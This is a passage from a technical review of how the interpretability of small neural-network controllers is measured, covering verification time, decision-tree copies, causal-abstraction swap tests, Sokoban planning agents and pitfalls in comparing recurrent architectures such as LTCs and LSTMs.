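Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the question asked and apply to the worst case in each class. A network with four neurons could easily be simpler to analyse than a tree with thousands of nodes. The researchers found some evidence that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones, but the proof rests on an unproven assumption about complexity classes. It also only separates networks of very different depths, such as 6 and 36 layers, so it would not distinguish small controllers of similar depth.

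Simple models can also lose their advantage when explanations have to be realistic. The smallest change that stops a car from braking might describe an impossible scene, such as a road that is both dry and flooded. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that must stay within the range of normal inputs. If a multilayer network classifies inputs as normal or not, explaining a decision diagram becomes about as hard, in complexity terms, as explaining a multilayer network.

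### Verification time

To verify a policy, an engineer sets limits on the state and specifies an action that would be unsafe within them. For the lunar lander, the engineer might ask whether any state close to the ground makes the policy fire an engine that pushes the craft down. A program called a solver either finds such a state or proves that none exists. The time the solver takes can serve as a measure of interpretability.

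Bastani and colleagues verified how robust a Pong policy was, meaning how far all the state variables could shift without changing the chosen action. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box-shaped region of states, so the check only has to find the nearest box with a different action. This check took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

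Kohler and colleagues object that the programs for verifying trees and networks differ too much for a fair comparison. In these tests, the result for the tree was also far more precise, and Bastani and colleagues had distilled the tree from a different network. These details alone probably don't explain such a large gap, but its exact size means little. A faster verifier for networks would shrink it without making any network easier to understand.

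In their own test, Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions for each environment by choosing ranges of states and actions. They verified only neural networks, to avoid mixing programs, and reported times only for questions where the solver proved that the action could not occur. Verification time rose steeply with the network's computing time and size. This supports using both as proxies among networks, though it largely confirms that bigger networks take longer to verify. The test cannot show whether trees are more interpretable than networks. Random questions may also be easier or harder than those a safety assessor would ask, and Kohler and colleagues say that designing questions to cover every risk is an open problem.

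Verification can help someone understand a policy as well as certify it. Bastani and colleagues had a 31-node tree with a perfect score in a simplified Pong, where the player keeps a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, which implies that the player never loses. The solver instead found a case near the edge of the screen in which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. They used that case to find the region where the tree chose badly, then repaired the tree by adding one question at the top. The repaired tree passed, and each verification took less than five seconds.

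But a policy can be verifiable and still too large to read. Bastani and colleagues' tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes. If it were perfectly balanced, a person would need only about 12 comparisons to find each action, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by Kohler and colleagues, accordingly calls deep VIPER trees explainable but not interpretable.

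### Copies that behave differently

The most common way to build a readable copy of a policy is to distill it into a decision tree. Of the 34 works Saulières lists that make such copies, 17 use decision trees and five use programs. If an engineer replaces the original network with the copy, only the copy's behaviour matters, but if the network stays in control, the copy is useful only as far as the two behave alike.

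A simplified tree and the network it copies can behave differently in the situations an engineer cares about. The solver found a mistake in the simplified Pong tree that the original network did not make, so verifying the tree would have given a false alarm about the network. A tree could also pass verification even though the network has a fault. Copies do not always perform as well as the original, either. Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves, but the average reward still fell from 8,898 to 5,023 on HalfCheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 on a walking robot. On one lunar lander task it rose from 149 to 233, so the tree performed better than the network but did not describe it well.

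The usual check is fidelity, the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. In one of Qian and colleagues' lunar lander tests, a tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned 46% of the network's reward and the regression earned 198%.

Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a student policy disagrees with the expert in a single state and earns nothing, because the reward depends on that state. Another student disagrees in all states but one and earns almost the full reward. A student with 99% fidelity could therefore fail to reproduce the one decision that caused a crash.

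### Controllers with memory

Kohler and colleagues' policies choose each action from the current state alone. The recurrent networks that dominate research on driving and flight also use their hidden state, so copying them into a tree that sees only the current state would lose what the hidden state contributes. For example, a tree that receives only the current image would have to steer the same way in every bend where low sun whites out the camera. Adding earlier frames or the hidden state to its inputs would fix this, but would make the tree harder to read.

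Researchers could unfold a recurrent network directly and count its operations. If the LTC solver takes six steps per frame, the 253 synapses of the driving NCP require 1,518 synapse calculations per frame. An LSTM with 19 neurons and the same 32 inputs needs 3,876 multiplications for its weights. If every LTC neuron were connected to all the others and to every input, the LTC would need 5,814 synapse calculations. A synapse calculation takes more work than a multiplication, so the densely wired LTC would take longer to work through than the LSTM. Whether the NCP would also take longer depends on how one counts the operations. A person simulating either LTC network would also have to carry 19 numbers from each frame to the next, compared with 38 for the LSTM, which also has a cell state. If the solver varied its number of steps with the input, the size of the unfolded program would change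 from frame to frame. Kohler and colleagues foresee this difficulty for any policy with such loops.

Verification also becomes harder, because the solver has to consider every hidden state that earlier images could have produced. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that, for a simple type of recurrent network, it is NP-hard just to decide whether any input sequence makes the network output "yes". The proof uses networks that count how many positions in a sequence differ from a stored sequence. For a controller, the equivalent question would be whether any sequence of camera images could make the car swerve.

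The same work considers Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the inputs by averaging how much each input adds to every combination of the others. Computing them for these recurrent networks is NP-hard even when the inputs are independent. According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), the task is tractable for linear recurrent networks, but this does not cover LSTMs and LTCs, which are nonlinear. A proof that the task is hard for both LSTMs and LTCs would not show which is harder in practice.

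That paper also shows that, for networks whose neurons take only two values, computing Shapley values is efficient when width and sparsity are fixed but remains hard when only depth is fixed. A similar theorem for continuous recurrent networks might eventually help distinguish small controllers by their wiring. It could show that Shapley values are efficient to compute for NCPs, which are narrow and sparse, but it would apply equally to a CT-RNN with the same wiring.

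## Testing whether a network carries out a stated algorithm

A decision tree can copy a network's actions without showing how the network arrives at them. A stricter definition of interpreting a network requires finding a simpler algorithm that matches its internal steps. The algorithm must be a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing a value inside the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. The proof that LTCs are dynamic causal models holds for any weights, but researchers have to check a causal abstraction separately for each trained network.

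### Matching a network to an algorithm

A simple candidate algorithm for lane keeping first computes the car's lateral offset $d$, in metres to the right of the lane centre, and its heading error $\mu$, in degrees to the right of the lane's direction. It then steers left by $4d + 2\mu$ degrees.

To compare this algorithm with a network, a researcher needs an abstraction map $\tau$, which translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. For example, $\tau$ might read the heading error from neurons 1 to 4 and the lateral offset from neurons 5 to 8. The map also determines which interventions match. Setting neurons 1 to 4 to activities that $\tau$ translates as 3 degrees matches setting $\mu$ to 3 in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that

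$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and Run gives the resulting values. Intervening on the network and translating the outcome should give the same answer as applying the matching intervention to the algorithm and running it.

An algorithm is a constructive abstraction if each of its variables has its own separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network that checks whether the first two of its four inputs are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. Two of its hidden neurons have the same activity exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so together they stand for the variable "the first pair matches".

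Trained networks usually don't keep each variable in its own group of neurons. An earlier study by Geiger and others found no groups that matched the variables in a network trained on the same task, but rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer revealed them. For example, if two neurons in a driving network track the sum and the difference of lateral offset and heading error, rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers heading error. The function that changes the coordinates is called the alignment map, $\phi$. It has to be reversible so that a researcher can change the heading error in the new coordinates and convert the result back into neural activity.

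### Swapping heading error between two frames

The test for the lane-keeping algorithm would go as follows.

1. Run the network on two camera frames, A and B, and record the hidden state for each.
2. Apply $\phi$ to both hidden states.
3. In A's result, replace the coordinates said to encode heading error with those from B.
4. Reverse $\phi$, let the network finish its calculation, and record the steering angle.
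5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two steering angles.

| Run | Lateral offset | Heading error | Steering by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | 0.5 m right | 1° right | 4° left |
| Frame B | 0.25 m left | 3° right | 5° left |
| Frame A with B's heading error | 0.5 m right | 3° right | 8° left |

The network should steer 8 degrees left after the swap, which it did in neither original run. If the chosen coordinates had no effect, it would still steer 4 degrees left. It would steer 5 degrees left if they contained everything the network uses to steer, and 1 degree left if they encoded lateral offset instead.

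Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. They usually find $\phi$ by distributed alignment search, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets, and gradient descent then adjusts $\phi$ until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs in which the network's output equals the algorithm's. Steering angles vary continuously, so for a driving network the researcher would also have to choose a tolerance, such as half a degree.

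A network could drive well but fail the test because it estimates the total correction, $4d + 2\mu$, directly from the image without computing the two terms separately. In that case, no swap would reliably produce the predicted 8 degrees. This would be evidence against the two-variable algorithm, but the network might still pass the test for a simpler one that estimates the correction and applies it.

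Memory and feedback make recurrent controllers harder to test. The effect of a swap may fade quickly because the network receives its true heading again in the next frame. In closed loop, the first steering response is the easiest to interpret, as it is when the scene is changed. A researcher could test a longer memory by replaying the same recorded images with and without the swap.

### Any algorithm fits any network

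Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as camera images are, because each pixel has a limited number of values.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
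- In every layer, at least one hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under the second assumption, the hidden state identifies the input, so $\phi$ can work like a lookup table that assigns each hidden state the values the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, the inverse of $\phi$ can return a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

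This allows even absurd algorithms, such as the following one for lane keeping. Let $s$ be the correct steering angle in degrees, and let $z$ be −1 in summer and 1 in winter. The algorithm computes $z$ and $w = s - 5z$, then steers by $w + 5z$. This sum equals $s$, so the algorithm always steers correctly. But replacing $z$ in a summer frame with its winter value, while keeping $w$ fixed, changes the steering by 10 degrees. If the steering is rounded to a fixed set of angles, the theorem implies that for any suitable network, some $\phi$ makes the network respond to swaps in exactly this way, even if the season has no influence on how it drives.

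An unrestricted definition therefore cannot rank controllers, because an LTC and an LSTM that both met the assumptions would both implement every algorithm for lane keeping. Some controllers may not meet the assumptions. For example, a network that discarded the colour of the sky would give the same hidden state for two images that differ only in that colour.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a feedforward network with three layers of 16 neurons to compare two pairs. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested where the network held its variables. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer helped locate the variables. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights. But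 an algorithm that began by copying the first input scored about 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" with the right name. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models' weights were random. A model with random weights cannot do the task, so the successful swaps must depend heavily on the map. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network performs the task.

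The maps did worse on unfamiliar inputs, scoring low when the test sentences used different names from those in the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

### Which maps to allow

The usual reply is to restrict the maps. Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. They accept even the unrestricted relation as "implementation", since a researcher can use it to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict the network's behavior in new situations, and that a complicated map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help. For lane keeping, a researcher could test this by training $\phi$ on gentle bends in summer and checking whether the swaps still worked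 on sharp bends in winter.

Linear maps are the most common choice, partly because later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, while the most complex nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps on this basis. Linear maps may also be too strict for recurrent controllers. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a vector's direction and its position in the sequence as the vector's length, which a linear map cannot separate.

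*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also be too permissive. Suppose a lane-keeping network's hidden state contains two numbers. The first, $a$, is −1 in summer and 1 in winter and has no effect on the steering. The second, $b$, is the steering angle in degrees. A researcher applies a reversible linear map to get the coordinates $p = a$ and $q = b - 5a$. Replacing a summer value of $p$ with a winter one, while keeping $q$ fixed, raises $b$ by 10 degrees. The network then passes every swap test for the absurd seasonal algorithm, because the map has tied a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

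The 2026 study found such false matches in real language models. The researchers tested the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made a language model appear to follow this rule. They also tested a more plausible algorithm for two-digit addition, with a variable for whether to carry a one. Swapping this variable could make the model answer 81 instead of 91 to 27 plus 64. But removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition, although other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss. The study also proves that rotations can produce false matches, but only under stricter conditions.

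These false matches are detectable. In the example, changing $a$ but not $b$ would have no effect on the steering. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: giving each variable a separate group of network variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

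No one has shown which restriction is right in general, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. To compare an LTC with an LSTM, researchers would at least need to choose the same class of maps for both in advance and report random networks' scores with those maps. Even then, with linear maps, a network that stored heading error linearly would score higher than one that did not, even if both used heading error in the same way.

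### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without requiring anyone to state that algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so Sun and Toneva's algorithm, Congruity, works with samples.

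1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task. The variant should still use the original's algorithm.
2. Check whether the first network's hidden activity is at least as close to its own variant's as to the second network's. Closeness here means how well a linear function can convert one network's activity into the other's. Score 1 if it is and 0 if not.
3. Do the same for the second network, and add the two results.
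4. Repeat for $n$ rounds. If the total is $S$, the Congruity score is $1 - |S/n - 1|$.

If the two networks use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant in about half of the rounds. The average total is then 1 per round, and Congruity is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the total is 2 per round and Congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, for each. Congruity was high for networks that shared an algorithm. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

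They then compared language models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models solve this task one way and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These averages agree with the earlier findings, although a few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected.

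A lane-keeping researcher could use Congruity to test whether an LTC and an LSTM trained on the same recordings had learned the same method. But making the variants requires knowing which parts of a network are unimportant, and a small controller may have few such parts. In the driving NCP that Wang and colleagues analysed, only three of the eight command neurons could be removed without ruining the driving. Even if the score were high, someone would still have to interpret one of the networks to explain either. The choice of maps also still matters. Sun and Toneva point out that their notion of a shared interpretation, too, becomes trivial if the maps are unrestricted.

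### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The studies by Sutter, Sun and their colleagues work mainly with language models, and none tests a controller. The closest evidence on controllers comes from recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each network is a stack of three convolutional LSTMs that runs three times before each move, and its hidden state has the same grid layout as the board. The networks are trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of how the game works.

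*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a network plans using two variables for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict these variables from the hidden state at that square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had probably computed the variables itself. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the network could extend, reject and replace these paths before moving. The paper also reports that changing these internal plans changed the agent's actions.

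*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a plan in the network that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then looked for the algorithm that builds the plan. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each with one value per square. The paper labels 59 of them "path channels" because high activity on a square marks the direction in which a box or the player will later leave it. According to the paper, the network starts paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so another path can take over.

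The labels were tested by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier time steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

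| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Channels for the path of the player | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe for the player | 20.7% |

The two highest rates are weak evidence of planning, because these channels come just before the output and changing them is much like changing the move itself. The 86.3% rate for box paths is better evidence, since those channels also store moves that are many steps away. The rate for the player's path is probably lower because that path matters only when the player is not pushing a box.

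These results do not establish a causal abstraction. The edits test whether individual variables affect the next move, but a full test would run the proposed planning algorithm as a program and compare its later moves with the network's after each change. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial, and they could not label 21 of the channels. However, their account passed a test of the kind Geiger and colleagues recommend. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and they got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. They studied one network in detail and found the same kinds of channels and weights in four others.

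A network that plays Sokoban is in some respects easier to interpret than one that drives. The player sees the whole board and chooses among four moves, and a researcher can read the network's plan for a square at the matching position in its hidden state. A 19-neuron lane-keeping network has no such layout, and its variables change continuously.

### Robot models that follow instructions

Researchers have also intervened on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) matched internal units to the most closely related words or action codes, and grouped units with similar meanings, such as speed or direction. Activating these groups changed the behaviour of one model in simulation and of another on a physical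 robot arm. This is evidence that the units influence movement, but it does not establish how the model computes a movement from the image and the instruction.

A network can also contain information that does not guide its actions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes recovered the link between instructions and objects with over 99% accuracy, and concludes that the models fail later, in the part that produces actions. Swaps are better suited to finding such a fault. If a robot is told to pick up a cup, a researcher could replace the internal value for "cup" with the one for "bowl" at successive stages and see at which stages the swap changes the arm's target. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies similar swaps, known as activation patching, to the action-producing parts of two robot models to locate where they process changes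 in the instruction.

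## Comparing the definitions across architectures

Two definitions of interpretability can rank the same controllers in opposite orders, even when researchers apply both correctly. Three made-up controllers, each with two hidden neurons, show how this happens.

### Three controllers that steer alike

Let $a$ be the car's offset to the right of the lane centre and $b$ its heading error to the right. Rescale both to have a variance of 1, and suppose they vary independently. Each controller steers by

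$$u = -(a + 0.5\,b)$$

where a negative number means left. The controllers differ only in what their neurons, $n_1$ and $n_2$, hold.

| Controller | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output | Mean absolute correlation with $u$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $a$ | $b$ | $-(n_1 + 0.5\,n_2)$ | 0.67 | 1 |
| Copying | $u$ | $u$ | $(n_1 + n_2)/2$ | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mixed | $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ | $-(1.06\,n_1 + 0.35\,n_2)$ | 0.63 | 0 |

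The correlation column gives Farsang and Grosu's score. The variance of $u$ is 1.25, so in the separate controller the absolute correlation with the steering is $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.894$ for $a$ and half that, 0.447, for $b$, which average to 0.67. The gap is a simple stand-in for the mutual information gap. For each of $a$ and $b$, it is the squared correlation of the best-matching neuron minus that of the other neuron. In the mixed controller, both neurons have a squared correlation of 0.5 with each of $a$ and $b$, so the gap is 0.

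These three controllers give the same results on any test of inputs and outputs, such as moving the lane, masking part of the scene or computing a gradient. The scores for neurons rank them differently. The copying controller is the most interpretable by correlation, but it ties for last by the gap, which ranks the separate controller first. A swap test with linear maps would give a third ranking, in which the separate and mixed controllers both pass as implementations of the two-variable algorithm and the copying controller fails because nothing in it holds the heading error alone.

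The separate and mixed controllers illustrate a general fact about networks. Suppose a recurrent controller updates its hidden state by $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$ and acts by $y_t = G(h_t)$. Choose any invertible matrix $M$ and describe the hidden state by $k = Mh$ instead. The controller

$$k_{t+1} = M\,F(M^{-1}k_t,\, x_t), \qquad y_t = G(M^{-1}k_t)$$

takes the same action as the original for every sequence of inputs. The rest of the network has compensated for the change of coordinates, but each neuron now holds a different mixture. (The copying controller is a different case, because nobody can recover $a$ and $b$ from $u$. It discards information that the steering does not need.)

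An architecture limits which versions of a controller a network can represent. An LSTM's gates multiply each cell's state separately, so rotating its hidden state usually gives a network that no LSTM of the same size can reproduce, whereas renumbering its neurons always gives another LSTM. An architecture might therefore favour some axes over others. The claim that LTC neurons are easier to read than LSTM neurons is about which axes training tends to find in each architecture.

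### Ranking architectures by two definitions

One way to check whether two definitions agree is to score the same architectures by both and compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation does this with

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of architectures and $d$ is the difference between an architecture's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

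Wang and colleagues compared their disentanglement scores with three measures of explanation length: the number of paths per neuron, questions per path, and new symbols an explanation introduces. These are the ranks from their driving results, where 1 is the best.

| Architecture | Mutual information gap | Paths per neuron | Questions per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| LSTM | 2 | 3 | 3 |
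| GRU | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ODE-RNN | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| CfC | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Feedforward | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The squared rank differences between the gap and the number of paths add up to 12, so $\rho = 1 - 72/210 = 0.657$. For questions per path they add up to 8, which gives 0.771. The ranking by new symbols is the same as the ranking by questions per path, so it also gives 0.771.

With only six architectures, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Two unrelated rankings of six would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.771 about 10% of the time, and at least as far as 0.657 about 18% of the time. One of the six, the ODE-RNN, also failed to learn the task. It completed 42% of the route, while every other network completed at least 92%, according to the appendix by Wang and colleagues. Without the ODE-RNN, all three correlations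 fall to 0.6, and with five architectures only perfect agreement would be significant.

The table gives the published correlations for all three tasks. Wang and colleagues adjusted the signs so that a positive number always means agreement.

| Task and score | Paths per neuron | Questions per path | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, gap | 0.427 | 0.505 | 0.449 |
| Pendulum, variance | −0.146 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
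| Pendulum, modularity | −0.114 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| HalfCheetah, gap | 0.422 | 0.504 | 0.481 |
| HalfCheetah, variance | 0.512 | 0.456 | 0.443 |
| HalfCheetah, modularity | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| Driving, gap | 0.657 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Driving, variance | 0.371 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Driving, modularity | 0.257 | 0.314 | 0.314 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap consistently agrees best with explanation length. This holds in eight of the nine comparisons, but variance agrees better for paths per neuron on HalfCheetah. They also suggest that definitions agree more closely on more complex tasks, because agreement is highest on the driving task.

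A simpler explanation for the high driving correlations is that they were probably calculated differently from the others. They can be reproduced exactly from the six published scores, but the Pendulum and HalfCheetah correlations can't be reproduced from the published averages. Wang and colleagues trained five networks of each architecture on those two tasks and probably ranked all 30 together, which mixes differences between architectures with differences between training runs. Ranking the six averages instead gives a correlation between the gap and paths per neuron of about 0.17 on Pendulum and 0.03 on HalfCheetah, while the correlations for questions per path are 0.77 and 0.35. At the level of architectures, the agreement therefore ranges from strong to almost none, depending on the measure of length.

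Some of the agreement may also be automatic, because both rankings come from the same decision trees. The tree paths define the behaviours that enter the gap, and the explanation measures count the same paths. A neuron that closely follows one state variable needs few splits and is also highly informative about the behaviours those splits define. Independent evidence would have to come from a measure that does not use the trees, such as the time people need to find a fault.

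An uninformative neuron can even make a network appear more interpretable under the tree-based measure. In the driving NCP, neuron 7's tree has no branches, so it counts as a very short explanation. Without that neuron, the NCP's average rises from 4.12 paths to about 4.6, and the NCP drops from second place to third, behind the LSTM, unless the other networks have such neurons too.

### The human study behind explanation length

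Wang and colleagues chose these measures of length because of an experiment with people. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave 900 online participants short sets of rules about aliens. Some rules stated which foods an alien likes in a given mood or weather, and others which medicine suits its symptoms. The researchers used aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a learning system, and none described a controller.

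Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or judged whether changing one condition would change the answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, leaving 52 to 70 people in each of the six experiments.

More complicated rules took longer to use. Each extra line added about one second, each extra term in a rule's output about two, and each newly defined concept about six. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both foods and medicines, while the effect of length was significant for only one. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time.

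People took roughly 8 to 13 seconds longer when a recurring concept had its own name and definition than when it stayed inside the rules. The researchers had expected the opposite. An explanation of a controller that names a behaviour such as "recovering on the right" might therefore be slower to use than one that repeats the conditions, at least for someone reading it for the first time.

The study is good evidence that length and new concepts slow people down, but it offers only limited support for ranking controllers. The GRU had the shortest explanations for driving and the CfC had the longest, but they differed by 1.6 paths per neuron, which adds less than two seconds of reading at one second per line.

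The measures also differ somewhat. Lage and colleagues lengthened the output of each rule because readers could skim the conditions quickly, but the questions that Wang and colleagues count on each path are conditions. Participants in the human study had to work out a new concept before they could apply a rule, while a new symbol in a driving explanation may be something already familiar, such as the car's speed.

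### What to hold fixed

Rankings also change with the task. The LSTM ranked last of the six architectures in modularity on HalfCheetah but first in driving. Its gap was smaller than the GRU's on Pendulum and HalfCheetah but larger in driving. Which of these two gated networks seems easier to interpret can therefore depend on the task tested. Networks compared on one task should also perform about equally well, since a network that keeps leaving the road visits different states from one that stays on it.

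For tasks with camera images, the comparison also depends on the perception network. Both Wang and colleagues, and Farsang and Grosu, gave every architecture a convolutional network of the same design, but training it jointly with each recurrent network can still produce different features. A readable neuron in an LTC may only be passing on a readable feature from the convolutional network. To control for this, researchers could train a perception network alongside one architecture, freeze it, and train every recurrent network on its output. They would have to repeat this with perception networks trained alongside the other architectures, so that no architecture always gets features that suit it.

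Comparing architectures also requires choosing which neurons to score. Wang and colleagues used the last hidden layer of the feedforward network, the command neurons of the NCP and the recurrent state of the others. To make the networks more alike, they gave the others an extra feedforward layer as large as the NCP's interneuron layer. The choice is still harder for the LSTM because it also has a cell state. Wang and colleagues note that their four-unit LSTM effectively has eight cells, but the layer they score has four. An LSTM could store the direction of the last bend in a cell whose output gate is nearly closed. The hidden state would then show almost no sign of that memory, so a score based on the hidden state would miss it.

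*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) shows that networks trained separately with identical settings can solve the same task in qualitatively different ways. The paper reduces each network's dynamics to a graph and uses the graphs to sort the networks into a handful of types. A network's activity on its training inputs only partly predicted its type, so activity recorded on ordinary roads may not reveal which mechanism a driving network has learned.

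*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks with adaptive time constants also learned the same relation between inputs and outputs through several internal structures, and recommends checking results over many independent runs. Farsang and Grosu trained each architecture three times. If an architecture produced a readable mechanism in half of its runs, there would be a one in eight chance that all three runs would be readable, and the same chance that none would be.

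Training can push a network toward one kind of mechanism. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses a simple task in which a network must recall a stimulus. Favouring small weights leads to a solution in which the input, memory and output share a single direction, whereas favouring low activity spreads the memory over many patterns of activity. The first solution would probably be much easier to interpret.

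Farsang and Grosu applied the same small weight penalty to all nine architectures. But a weight in an LSTM and a conductance in an LRC have different functions, so the penalty may favour small weights more strongly in one architecture than in another.

### Equal neurons or equal parameters

Size is the hardest property to equalise. Wang and colleagues matched the number of neurons because their scores apply to neurons. Farsang and Grosu did the same because matching the number of parameters had made the rival models less interpretable, though they don't report by how much.

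The parameter counts show how different the two kinds of matching are. An LSTM with $n$ units and $m$ inputs has

$$4n(n + m + 1)$$

parameters, because each of its three gates and its candidate for new content needs weights for the inputs, weights for the hidden state and an offset. With 19 units and 32 inputs, this comes to 3,952. Farsang and Grosu's equations for the LRC with synaptic activation have five numbers per connection and four per neuron. For 19 neurons and the same 32 inputs, that makes 4,921.

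| Network with 32 inputs | Neurons needed for about 4,900 parameters |
|---|---|
| LRC with synaptic activation | 19 |
| LSTM | 22 |
| GRU | 27 |
| CT-RNN with one weight per connection | 55 |

Matching parameter counts therefore adds only three neurons to the LSTM but nearly triples the number in the CT-RNN. Three extra neurons would probably not make an LSTM much harder to understand, but they could lower its score, because Farsang and Grosu average the correlation over all neurons. If the three new neurons had no correlation with the steering and the original 19 were unchanged, the LSTM's summer score would fall from 0.450 to 0.389.

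Whether to match networks by neuron count or parameter count depends on the purpose. Neuron count matters for plotting all the activity on one page, and parameter count matters when on-board memory is limited. Training each architecture at several sizes and plotting its score against both counts would avoid having to choose. It would also show whether an LTC with 19 neurons is easier to interpret than the smallest LSTM that drives equally well, which may have fewer than 19 neurons.

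### The LSTM in two driving studies

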